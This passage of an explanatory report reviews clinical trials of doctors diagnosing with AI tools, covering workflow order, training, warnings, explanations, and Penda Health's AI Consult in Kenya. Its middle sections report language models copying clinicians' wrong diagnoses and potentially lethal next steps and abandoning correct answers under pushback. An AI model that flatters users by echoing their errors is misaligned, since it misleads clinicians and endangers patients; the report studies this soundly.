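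| Accuracy of the AI | Doctor's accuracy, AI-first | Doctor's accuracy, AI-second |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72.5% | 75.6% |
| 80% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 90% | 83.8% | 82.2% |

Even on that assumption, having the AI go first gives better results once the AI is right more than 80% of the time, because doctors then get little bad advice. The AI in Everett's trial was above that threshold or close to it. It averaged 87% on the six vignettes and the doctors averaged 75%, so a workflow that made doctors more open to the AI's suggestions was likely to do well. If the vignettes had been chosen because GPT-4 failed on them, having the doctor go first could have given better results.

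Vignettes also favour an AI more generally, because somebody has already taken the history, examined the patient, ordered the tests and left out most of what was irrelevant. Everett and colleagues point out that language models have trained on many texts in this format. The AI may be less accurate in a real clinic, and a hospital would need to know how much less to find its place in the table above.

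The formula also counts every error as equally bad. At 90% AI accuracy, having the AI go second reduces the invented doctor's abandoned right answers by 1.25 points but increases her missed corrections by 2.8 points. A hospital could still prefer this order, but only if it considered talking a doctor out of a correct diagnosis more than 2.25 times as bad as failing to talk her out of a wrong one. Some people might hold that view because they think a new tool should above all do no harm. No trial can settle whether they are right, because the question is one of values.

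### The doctor's answer also changes the AI's

In the AI-second group, the AI was instructed to analyse the case by itself before considering the doctor's input. But the person supervising Everett's sessions noticed in the transcripts that the AI's analysis often closely resembled what the doctor had just typed.

The researchers checked this in 58 cases from two of the vignettes, 29 from each group. They compared the AI's diagnoses in both groups with the first answers of doctors in the AI-second group. The AI's list included all three of a doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had been given her answers, and in 3% when it hadn't, which is the overlap to expect by coincidence. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

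This probably happens because a language model produces each word from all the text it has received, and an instruction to ignore part of that text doesn't remove its influence. Everett and colleagues also point to training that rewards answers people like, since people tend to like answers that agree with them.

Two vignettes are little evidence, but a much larger study found the same thing. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, ran 67 sets of answers from Everett's doctors through GPT-4o, a later version of GPT-4, 20 times each. The model's list included at least three of the doctor's diagnoses in 8.3% of runs when it was given only the case, and in 79.4% when it was also given the doctor's answers.

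Their main experiment used 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 versions of eight models from several companies. The researchers gave each model the case alone, then with an expert's diagnoses and next steps, then with a flawed set. They made the flawed set by deleting the correct diagnosis from the list and replacing the expert's next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might suggest.

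When the models saw the expert's list, they included the correct diagnosis more often, by 20.4 points on average. But the expert's list contained the correct diagnosis, so a model could include it by copying. This makes the increase a weak reason for doctors to share their lists with an AI. An AI that repeats a diagnosis the doctor already has helps her little, except perhaps in choosing among her own candidates.

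The flawed list lowered the models' rate of including the correct diagnosis by 5.4 percentage points on average, and GPT-4o's by 29.8. The newest models were less affected, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro was barely affected. The models also repeated flawed next steps from the list. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps that reviewers had judged capable of causing or hastening a patient's death in at least one of its 20 attempts.

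Doctors would most want a second opinion when they have missed the diagnosis, and those are the cases in which entering their own diagnoses first makes the AI's answer worse. The doctor can't easily tell that this is happening. If she types in three wrong diagnoses and the AI's supposedly independent list contains all three, she will reasonably feel more confident in them.

In the invented example, suppose the AI is shown the doctor's answer, agrees with her whenever she is right, and is right in only 60% of the cases she gets wrong. Its overall accuracy is still 90%, because it is right in the 75% of cases she gets right and in another 15%. But it can now correct her in only 15% of cases instead of 22.5%, and team accuracy falls from about 84% to 82.5%, even though the AI no longer misleads her. A hospital that checked only the AI's accuracy would miss this fall. The fall would be larger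 if seeing her own diagnoses repeated made her less willing to change them.

### Recording the impression without showing it to the AI

Lopez and colleagues recommend a "model-first" workflow for models that conform easily, in which the AI produces its list before the clinician enters any reasoning. This may sound like an argument for AI-first, but the AI can finish its list before the doctor enters her reasoning without the doctor seeing it. Everett's two groups each protected one side from the other, and neither protected both:

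| | Doctor answers before seeing the AI's answer | AI answers before seeing the doctor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Everett's AI-first group | No | Yes |
| Everett's AI-second group | Yes | No |
| Impression recorded but withheld from the AI | Yes | Yes |

The arrangement in the bottom row is easy to build. The software stores the doctor's impression, sends the AI only the facts of the case, and then shows her the AI's answer. If a hospital wants an impression-first rule for diagnosis with a language model, this is the version to use, because otherwise the rule protects the doctor's independence but lets her impression influence the AI's answer.

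Facts and opinions will be harder to keep apart in a clinic than in a trial. A doctor who suspects a blood clot in the lung asks about leg swelling and recent flights, so her notes contain more about clots than about anything else. An AI that reads the notes gets her suspicion along with the facts, even if nobody sends it her diagnosis. Vignette trials avoid this problem because the doctor doesn't choose what goes into the case.

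The doctor's and the AI's judgements also stop being separate once they start discussing the case. Lopez and colleagues challenged the models' diagnoses with arguments they had written for fictional clinicians. GPT-4o switched from a right diagnosis to a plausible wrong one 97% of the time, and from a wrong diagnosis to the right one every time. The versions of GPT-5 with extra reasoning switched to a wrong diagnosis only 6% to 7% of the time, but accepted a right one only 26% to 28% of the time. A doctor who persuades GPT-4o has learned almost nothing about whether she is right, so software should keep the AI's first answer on screen, unaltered, next to any later answer.

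Where a hospital can't withhold the doctor's opinion from the model, a simple alternative is to label it as uncertain. The researchers added a sentence in which the clinician said she wasn't confident in her reasoning. With this sentence, GPT-5 without extra reasoning recovered the roughly ten points it had lost to flawed lists and kept its gains from expert ones. The label was less reliable at stopping GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous next steps.

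### What happens when the AI answers independently

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) came close to the withheld design in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*. They gave 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists in France, up to ten difficult kidney cases. The 53 doctors in the AI group answered first, then saw a suggestion from GPT-5 and could revise their answers. The suggestion was the same whatever the doctor had written.

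Doctors who used GPT-5 had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% for the group without it. The figure for GPT-5 alone was 77.1%. Of the 178 wrong answers for which GPT-5 had offered the right one, doctors corrected 85 and kept 93, a correction rate of 47.8%.

Only one of 69 initially right answers (1.5%) became wrong after a wrong suggestion. The 69 appear to include cases in which GPT-5 was also right, so the share of wrong suggestions that misled doctors is probably higher, but the published figures don't show by how much. Whatever the exact share, these doctors lost far more by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice, and an impression-first rule is meant to prevent doctors from following bad advice.

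The trial had no AI-first group, so it can't show whether the order made the doctors stubborn. A Chinese study, *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026), compared both orders. It tested PULSE, which combines a language model with a search of the medical literature, on 82 rare hormone disorders. Five junior specialists worked serially, diagnosing each case alone before reviewing PULSE's answer. Three other junior specialists and three residents worked concurrently, with PULSE's answer beside the case from the start.

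The two groups were similarly accurate. Doctors in the serial group ranked the correct diagnosis first in 48% to 56% of cases, depending on the doctor, and those in the concurrent group in 45% to 62%. PULSE alone did so in 57% of cases, and junior specialists without it in 35%. But the serial group's final diagnoses were much closer to PULSE's, with a correlation of 0.72 to 0.88, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 in the concurrent group.

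Doctors who committed to a diagnosis first agreed with the AI more in this study, whereas Fogliato's radiologists who committed first agreed with it less. The groups here were tiny, the researchers didn't assign doctors to them at random, and only the concurrent group included residents. It may also matter that a doctor in the serial group returns to a case with the AI's answer as the only new information, so she can do little except accept or reject it. Whatever the reason, hospitals shouldn't assume that a doctor who has written down a diagnosis will keep it.

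The concurrent doctors' greater independence didn't clearly help them either. They were right when PULSE was wrong in 4% to 17% of cases, and wrong when it was right in 7% to 24%.

### Whether to require an impression first

The case for a mandatory impression rests partly on effects that these trials didn't measure. A doctor who sees the AI's list first may never think of a diagnosis that isn't on it, and she can't find out afterwards what she would have thought. Reasoning first may also guard against deskilling. An essay in Time describes a Duke University team's test of an AI that looks for swelling and tiny bleeds on brain scans. The AI helped expert radiologists find them but often mistook harmless blurs for something dangerous, so the team concluded that radiologists should read the scan carefully before turning to the tool. That advice suits an AI with many false alarms better than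 it suits a language model that outscores the doctor.

Doctors in Everett's AI-second group still improved by seven points, so anyone who thinks the rule's unmeasured benefits are large can adopt it and still keep most of the AI's help.

However, the AI-first group did at least as well overall and better on the most important decisions. People who already have an answer tend to underuse advice. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people typically moved only about 30% of the way towards someone else's estimate, although the pathologists in their own study gave the AI more weight than that. Most of Everett's doctors also engaged with the AI when they saw its answer first. Only 3 of the 27 in the AI-first group typed nothing beyond the required input, compared with 14 of the 43 in the AI-second group. One AI-first doctor correctly objected to the system's description of a patient as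 having a fever, since the temperature was 99.6°F.

The rule that doctors go first may also slow them down. Cases took an average of 688 seconds in the AI-second group and 631 in the AI-first group, though this difference could be due to chance. Excluding the doctors who broke the procedure widened the gap to 92 seconds, which would add up to about half an hour over 20 such patients.

If the aim is accuracy, the evidence on balance doesn't justify requiring doctors to record their own impression first for every diagnosis made with a strong language model. The rule makes more sense where the AI is weaker than the doctors using it, or where nobody has yet measured how well it performs on the hospital's own patients. Even then, doctors shouldn't show the AI their impression before it answers.

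A hospital that does adopt the rule has to get doctors to follow it. Six of Everett's 70 doctors failed to follow the procedure on every case, and all six were in the AI-second group, where they made up 14%. Some pasted in the case without their own answers, which kept the AI's opinion independent of theirs, and others didn't start a new conversation for each case. The imbalance between the groups isn't surprising, because the AI-second procedure had more steps to get wrong. But these doctors were paid volunteers who had just watched a demonstration and had a supervisor on the call. They had also been working faster than the rest of their group, since removing them raised its average time per case. Doctors in a busy clinic would have more reason to skip steps.

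Software can hide the AI's answer until doctors have typed their own, but it can't make them think before typing. In the kidney trial, doctors in the AI group put the correct diagnosis in their top three only 25.4% of the time before seeing GPT-5's suggestion, compared with 37.2% in the group that worked without AI. Chance may explain part of the gap, as may the larger number of trainees in the AI group. But these were unpaid volunteers, and some may have entered a quick guess because they knew a better answer was coming. If so, some of the 85 corrections were of mistakes the doctors wouldn't have made working alone. A hospital could test for this by withholding the AI in a random sample of low-risk cases, telling doctors in advance in only some of them, and comparing first impressions between the cases where doctors were told and those where they weren't.

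## Wrong AI advice: whether training, warnings and explanations protect doctors

Hospitals can also let doctors see the AI's answer whenever they like, and try to help them judge it better. They can train doctors to question AI, warn them about doubtful answers, explain where an answer came from, or let them learn from what happened to earlier patients.

### Twenty hours of training

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan. All had already completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations, ordinary reference sources, or both. Half the physicians got error-free recommendations,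 and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six vignettes.

Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the top diagnosis alone, it was 18.3 percentage points. According to MedPath, a website that reproduces trial registrations, physicians earned 18 marks for the most accurate top diagnosis, 9 for a reasonable alternative and 0 for a wrong one. Some of the 18.3-point gap may therefore come from physicians choosing a reasonable alternative instead of the most accurate diagnosis.

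These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the group with errors still received good advice on three of its six cases. If both groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the other three would be about 28 points. NEJM Clinician, a research digest for doctors, reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The others could hardly have been misled by advice they hadn't read, so the gap among those who did read it may be nearer 40 points.

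The gap overstates the harm from wrong advice because it also includes the benefit of correct advice. As in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the comparison was with correct advice rather than no advice.

So doctors who have had 20 hours of training are still vulnerable. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because everyone had taken the course. Untrained doctors might have lost 25 points instead of 14, which would mean the course prevented nearly half the loss, or they might have lost 14 as well. Testing this would require both trained and untrained doctors, with and without planted errors in each group. A trial with 60 participants, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, also recruited only trained doctors.

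The kind of training may matter more than the number of hours. In 2021, *Do as AI say* proposed a "calibration phase", in which doctors would practise on cases chosen to show where a particular AI does well and where it does badly. This could teach them where to look for errors, whereas a doctor who has only learned that AI makes mistakes must either check everything or guess what to check. Such practice is harder to arrange for language models because they change quickly. Qazi's next trial already used ChatGPT-5.1, and a doctor who had memorised the weak spots of GPT-4o might have looked for errors in the wrong places.

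### Warnings from other models

The next trial, a preprint from June 2026, tried telling doctors which answers to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six vignettes with ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. The physicians could again consult or ignore the recommendations. One group, chosen at random, also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests. The second was an accuracy rating and traffic-light colour for each case, based on the average of three language models from different families.

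The physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the errors lowered scores as much as they did in the earlier trial, the cues recovered about half the loss. This estimate is rough because the two trials involved different doctors and different versions of ChatGPT, and the confidence interval runs from a tenth of the loss to nearly all of it.

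The two cues should work differently. The benchmark figure is the same for every case, so it can only make a doctor more or less wary of all the advice. If she is more wary, she will follow fewer wrong recommendations but also reject some that would have corrected her own mistakes. The figure may even have been misleading in this trial, because ChatGPT's recommendations were wrong in half the vignettes, whatever its record on benchmarks. The traffic light can direct her doubt at a particular answer. It probably accounted for most of the effect, but this is a guess because every physician in the group saw both cues. Separating their effects would require two more groups, one shown only the benchmark figure and one shown only the light.

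Qazi and colleagues call the cues a way "to preserve clinical judgment", but a doctor could have raised her score by ignoring ChatGPT whenever the light was red, without examining a single recommendation. She would then be relying on three other AI systems instead of ChatGPT. Her patients would still be better off if the three were right, but software could also withhold the red-lit answers or send them back for another attempt. The best reason for showing them to her is that the three models will sometimes flag a correct answer, and she may recognise that it's correct. A trial comparing warned doctors with doctors who never saw the doubtful answers would test this.

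Planted errors are also easy for the traffic light to flag. The researchers altered ChatGPT's recommendations, so the other models were not particularly likely to make the same mistakes. They might share a real error, because language models learn from much of the same text, and a case unusual enough to cause an error in one may cause the same error in the others. The light would then be green for a wrong answer, and the doctor would think that three more systems had checked it.

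In an invented example, a doctor is right and the AI is wrong in 100 cases. With no traffic light, she gives up her right answer in 40 of them. With the light, she gives it up in 10% of the cases where it's red and 60% of those where it's green.

| Wrong AI answers that get a red light | Right answers the doctor gives up, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 15 |
| 60% | 30 |
| 40% | 40 |
| 20% | 50 |

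With these figures, the light does harm if it catches fewer than 40% of the wrong answers. The trial's errors were planted, so a hospital can't use it to work out what percentage the light would catch in practice. The hospital could estimate this by collecting cases in which its own AI was wrong and checking how many the other models would have marked red. It would also need to count the right answers they would have marked red, since each of those may stop the AI from correcting a doctor's mistake.

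### Showing where the AI looked

Explanations are meant to show doctors why the AI reached its answer, so that they notice when the reason is bad. Malcom and Smith note in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers to let clinicians review the logic behind their software.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. They judged two cases without AI, three with a reasonably accurate model, and three with a model the researchers had deliberately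 biased. One biased model, for example, rated pneumonia as likely if the patient was 80 or older. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the X-rays.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives their accuracy with it:

| | AI's prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
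| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. The heatmaps recovered 2.3 of those points, which could be due to chance. Even at the favourable end of the confidence interval, the heatmaps would have recovered 7.2 points, less than two thirds of the loss.

The heatmaps did reveal the fault by highlighting areas of low bone density, which are irrelevant to pneumonia, in patients over 80. But a clinician had to notice that the highlighted areas were bone and infer that the model was picking up the patient's age. Two thirds of the participants didn't know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, so they had little reason to look for this. Jabbour said that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it's communicating. Training might help more when combined with heatmaps than it does alone,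 because a clinician who had seen one model rely on age might recognise when another did.

This is hard to reconcile with the mammography study in which radiologists followed altered recommendations half as often once they had heatmaps. Jabbour's result is better evidence about heatmaps because clinicians were randomly assigned to see them or not, whereas the mammography readers always got them in the last round. Still, breast radiologists read images all day, unlike most hospital clinicians, so they could plausibly benefit more from heatmaps.

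One study of specialists gives little support to that idea. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes how 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans alone, then with an AI's prediction, and finally with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heatmap, but the second rise could be due to chance. Practice should also have helped them in the last round. However, the study measured overall accuracy, so the heatmaps may have helped more in the few cases where the AI was wrong. Chanda and colleagues cite other research in which heatmaps made radiologists defer faster to the AI's diagnoses, right or wrong.

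### Giving reasons in words

A language model can give its reasons in sentences, which are easier to follow than coloured patches. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 US radiologists were given 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

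Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2), and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis without reasoning. This is the strongest result in favour of explanations. Spitzer and colleagues think it came about because the reasoning helped radiologists to spot GPT-4's errors. Their figures on how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 don't fit that account well:

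| Format | Diagnosis right, explanation right | Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |
| Ranked list (first diagnosis) | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

The last column is the best available comparison between formats, although it doesn't measure how often GPT-4 misled radiologists. They shared its wrong diagnosis just as often with the reasoning as without it. In the middle column, they agreed with a right diagnosis slightly more often when the steps behind it were faulty than when they were sound. If they had been checking the steps, the faulty ones should have put some of them off. They may have been judging GPT-4's diagnosis against the images and paying little attention to its reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues note that a model's explanation may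 not reflect how it reached its answer, so even careful checking of the steps has limits.

Some of the benefit also came from GPT-4 being right more often when it had to reason step by step (80% of cases) than when it gave only a diagnosis (75%). The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after adjusting for whether GPT-4 was correct. It was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases in which GPT-4 did equally well in every format, but this excluded the cases where the format mattered most.

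So written reasoning may well make doctors more accurate, mainly by improving the advice and making them more likely to follow it. It protected them against wrong advice no better than a bare diagnosis did. The ranked list did much worse, perhaps because five named possibilities look complete and doctors stop thinking of others. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that lists may suit more accurate models, where considering only the listed diagnoses does less harm.

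### Citing sources

Citations give a doctor something more solid to check, since she can read the passage and decide whether it supports the answer. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians were 57 percentage points less likely to keep a right answer when they thought a passage supported the AI's wrong one. Citations also helped physicians accept correct advice. Those who had started out wrong took the AI's correction in 93 of 121 decisions when they thought the citations supported it, but in only 17 of 50 when they didn't.

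Relying on apparent support was reasonable. When most of the physicians rating a question thought that at least one passage supported the AI's answer, the answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they saw no support. If the physicians had treated supported answers as warily as unsupported ones, they would have kept about 13 more right answers but missed about 52 corrections. Telling doctors to distrust citations in general would therefore have lost about four times as many right answers as it saved.

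The doctors needed to tell a passage that establishes an answer from one that is only about the same disease or drug. Chanda and colleagues suggest that software could flag cases where its search found only weak material, mark whether a source establishes the answer or is only on the same subject, or require an explicit check before a doctor changes her mind.

There is already some reason to doubt the last of these. Before the physicians could revise an answer, they had to rate whether each cited passage contained enough information to support the AI's answer, regardless of whether they thought that answer was correct. When they judged that a passage supported a wrong AI answer, they still gave up their own right answer in most cases.

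The study leaves some doubt about how much the citations caused this. The physicians rated the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so those already starting to agree with it may have rated them generously. Nobody saw the AI's answers without citations, and the numbers are small. On the other hand, the researchers hid the names of the guidelines and textbooks, and in a real clinic a passage might be more persuasive if it carried the name of a respected guideline.

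### Learning from what happens to patients

Doctors who can't spot bad advice might still learn from their patients' outcomes. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) gave physicians unusually good conditions for doing so. In the first of two experiments, 105 physicians treated 60 imaginary patients for an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as not very sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately found out whether the patient recovered.

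Whatever their label, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians still gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating for both was 50.

In the second experiment, with 118 other physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians gave it to 78% of the highly sensitive patients and 37% of the rest, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively, when the correct rating was zero. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public.

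In the first experiment, the labels looked true because physicians followed them. An average physician gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive and 17 of the 30 others. About 19 patients in the first group would then recover and only 14 in the second, because fewer of the second group got a drug that worked. To notice that the labels were wrong, a physician had to compare only the treated patients in each group, whose recovery rates would have been about the same.

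That can't explain the second experiment, where both groups recovered equally often whatever the physician did. Physicians who gave more of the drug in that experiment tended to think better of it. An average physician would have seen about 16 treated patients recover in the highly sensitive group and 8 in the other. If she relied on the number of successes she remembered and ignored how many patients recovered without treatment, she would believe that the drug worked and that the labels were accurate.

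Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI's labels may have been sensible at first. The physicians knew nothing about the disease and hadn't been told whether the AI was experimental or well tested, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. This excuses their treatment decisions better than their ratings of how well the drug had worked, which they gave after 60 patients. The study also used a simplified task and recruited the physicians through an online survey platform that relied on them to state their own profession.

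Scepticism didn't seem to help either. In the first experiment, physicians who thought the AI less reliable, or who had a more negative attitude to AI, showed no sign of being less influenced by the labels. That is discouraging for training that aims mainly to make doctors more suspicious.

Doctors will find it harder to learn from outcomes in real clinics than in these experiments. Outcomes may take months to appear, another doctor may see them, and treated patients usually differ from untreated ones in ways that affect their recovery. A hospital can still make a comparison that individual doctors don't. For each AI label, it can compare recovery rates among treated and untreated patients and show its doctors the result. In the first experiment, the rates would have been 70% with treatment and 20% without it for both labels. But the average physician in that experiment left only about three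 highly sensitive patients untreated. If doctors almost always follow the AI's label, the hospital will have too few patients to compare and will need a trial to find out whether the AI is right.

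## AI Consult in Kenya: AI that checks a decision already made

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi and uses a language model tool called AI Consult to check clinicians' work during the visit. The clinician writes down what she has found or decided, and AI Consult then comments on it. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe on their own after three years of study and a supervised year in practice.

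The first version, which Penda introduced in 2024, gave advice only when clinicians pressed a button. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months, but some clinicians skipped the tool when they felt sure of a case. Clinicians can feel sure and be wrong, so a check that runs only when they request it will miss some of their mistakes. In January 2025, Penda launched a second version that ran automatically.

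### One visit

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a visit by a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, the clinical officer, thought he had a cold. She then got a yellow alert to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened, heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri said that without the alert, she would have sent him home.

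During a visit, the clinician fills in the patient's main complaint, her notes on the history and examination, the tests she wants, her diagnosis and the medicines. Each time she finishes a field and moves on, the software sends the record so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model takes under three seconds on average to return a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider.

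A green tick means that the model found no problem. A yellow bell means a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a possible danger to the patient, and she must view and acknowledge a message before continuing. She can then keep her entry or change it, and the model checks any changed entry again. These colours rate the clinician's work, whereas the traffic light in the trial by Qazi and colleagues rated the AI's.

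Penda first tried running the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change.

The workflow is therefore AI-second only within each field. By the time the clinician writes a diagnosis, she may have seen the AI's comments on her history and tests, so only her first entry is fully independent. Njeri examined the boy's heart because of an alert, and her final assessment depended on what she heard. To record an independent diagnosis, a clinic would have to hold back the earlier alerts, and clinicians would sometimes miss examinations like that one.

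### Fewer errors in the records

From January to April 2025, Penda gave the second version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians in 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, which Korom and colleagues published that July, compares visits to clinicians who had it with visits to those who didn't. The paper gives the total as 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579.

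To count errors, 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. After the first month, which Penda treated as a settling-in period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than clinicians without it.

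These are relative reductions. The paper's other figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. The physicians still found a treatment error in about half the visits where the clinician had the tool.

When two physicians scored the same visit, they agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error. Random disagreement like this is more likely to hide a real difference than to create one. A bigger problem is that the physicians scored visits from the written record alone. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it, partly because AI Consult prompts clinicians to add missing details. A clinician who gave equally good care but wrote less could have scored worse. Longer notes may therefore explain some of the improvement, especially in history-taking,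 where errors fell by 32%.

OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians who judged the records, and took part in the analysis. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI and ten at Penda. The physicians didn't know which group each record came from, which limits how much these interests could have affected the scores.

### No clear effect on patients

A mostly different team, which included three researchers from the first study, then ran a randomized trial with funding from the Gates Foundation. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,691 patients who visited Penda's 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned the 103 clinical officers, rather than the patients, to work with or without the tool, because an officer who switched back and forth could have applied what she learned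 from the alerts to patients in the comparison group.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned hospital or emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the split between patients with and without the tool was uneven across clinics. One clinic, for example, contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it. The 23% decrease in treatment failures reported by Michigan Public is the adjusted figure. With or without adjustment,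 the difference could be due to chance.

The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. That is a large effect to expect in primary care, where many conditions clear up with little treatment, as co-author Alastair Denniston points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that a large benefit is unlikely but a modest one is possible.

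The researchers partly blame a lower-than-expected failure rate, but the comparison group's 2.0% rate was what they had planned for. The trial's bigger limitation was that it was designed to detect only a large effect. The researchers estimate that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. Co-author Bilal Mateen estimated that finding a meaningful difference would take about 139,000.

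Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 of the records, and the odds of a better rating for diagnosis and for treatment plan were each about 1.7 times as high with the tool. But the researchers found no clear difference on several specific tasks, including correct antibiotic use and the diagnosis of high blood pressure. With the tool, clinicians newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults they checked, compared with 5.5% without it, a gap that could be due to chance. Some of the other comparisons involved few patients, but these results are a reason not to assume that a better-rated record always means better care.

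There were 27 hospitalisations and six deaths across the two groups, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

### Alerts that clinicians ignored

The same six physicians reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts. They rated the AI's advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 alerts, neutral in 40, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. The trial's clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

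The physicians thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 716 cases. At least 634 of these must have involved advice the physicians had rated safe and appropriate, because only 82 alerts received any other rating. So the main problem at red alerts was under-reliance. Clinicians had to acknowledge each warning, but many still didn't act on it, or acted on only part of it.

Ignoring an alert can have serious consequences. During the first study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the AI had issued several red alerts, including advice to give oxygen. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw the alerts, because this happened in the early weeks, when red alerts didn't display reliably and the software didn't yet track acknowledgements.

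For clinicians without access, Penda ran AI Consult silently and recorded the alerts they would have received. The alerts made little difference at first, as 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with at least one red alert unresolved. Penda then coached its clinicians and showed each one how often they left alerts unresolved and how they ranked against their colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

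The tool's benefit also grew, from 4% fewer treatment errors in the first month to 13% fewer afterwards. Practice and software improvements may explain some of that growth, but a clinic that installed AI Consult without the coaching might not get the same results.

Penda's ranking counts an unresolved red alert against a clinician even when the AI is wrong. One clinician complained that the AI objected to injections even when the notes said the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Only about 4% of red alerts give bad advice, so pressure to resolve them will usually help patients. That pressure would become more dangerous if the AI got worse. Penda could reduce the risk by leaving out of the ranking any alerts that a senior clinician had judged wrong.

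### When the AI approves a mistake

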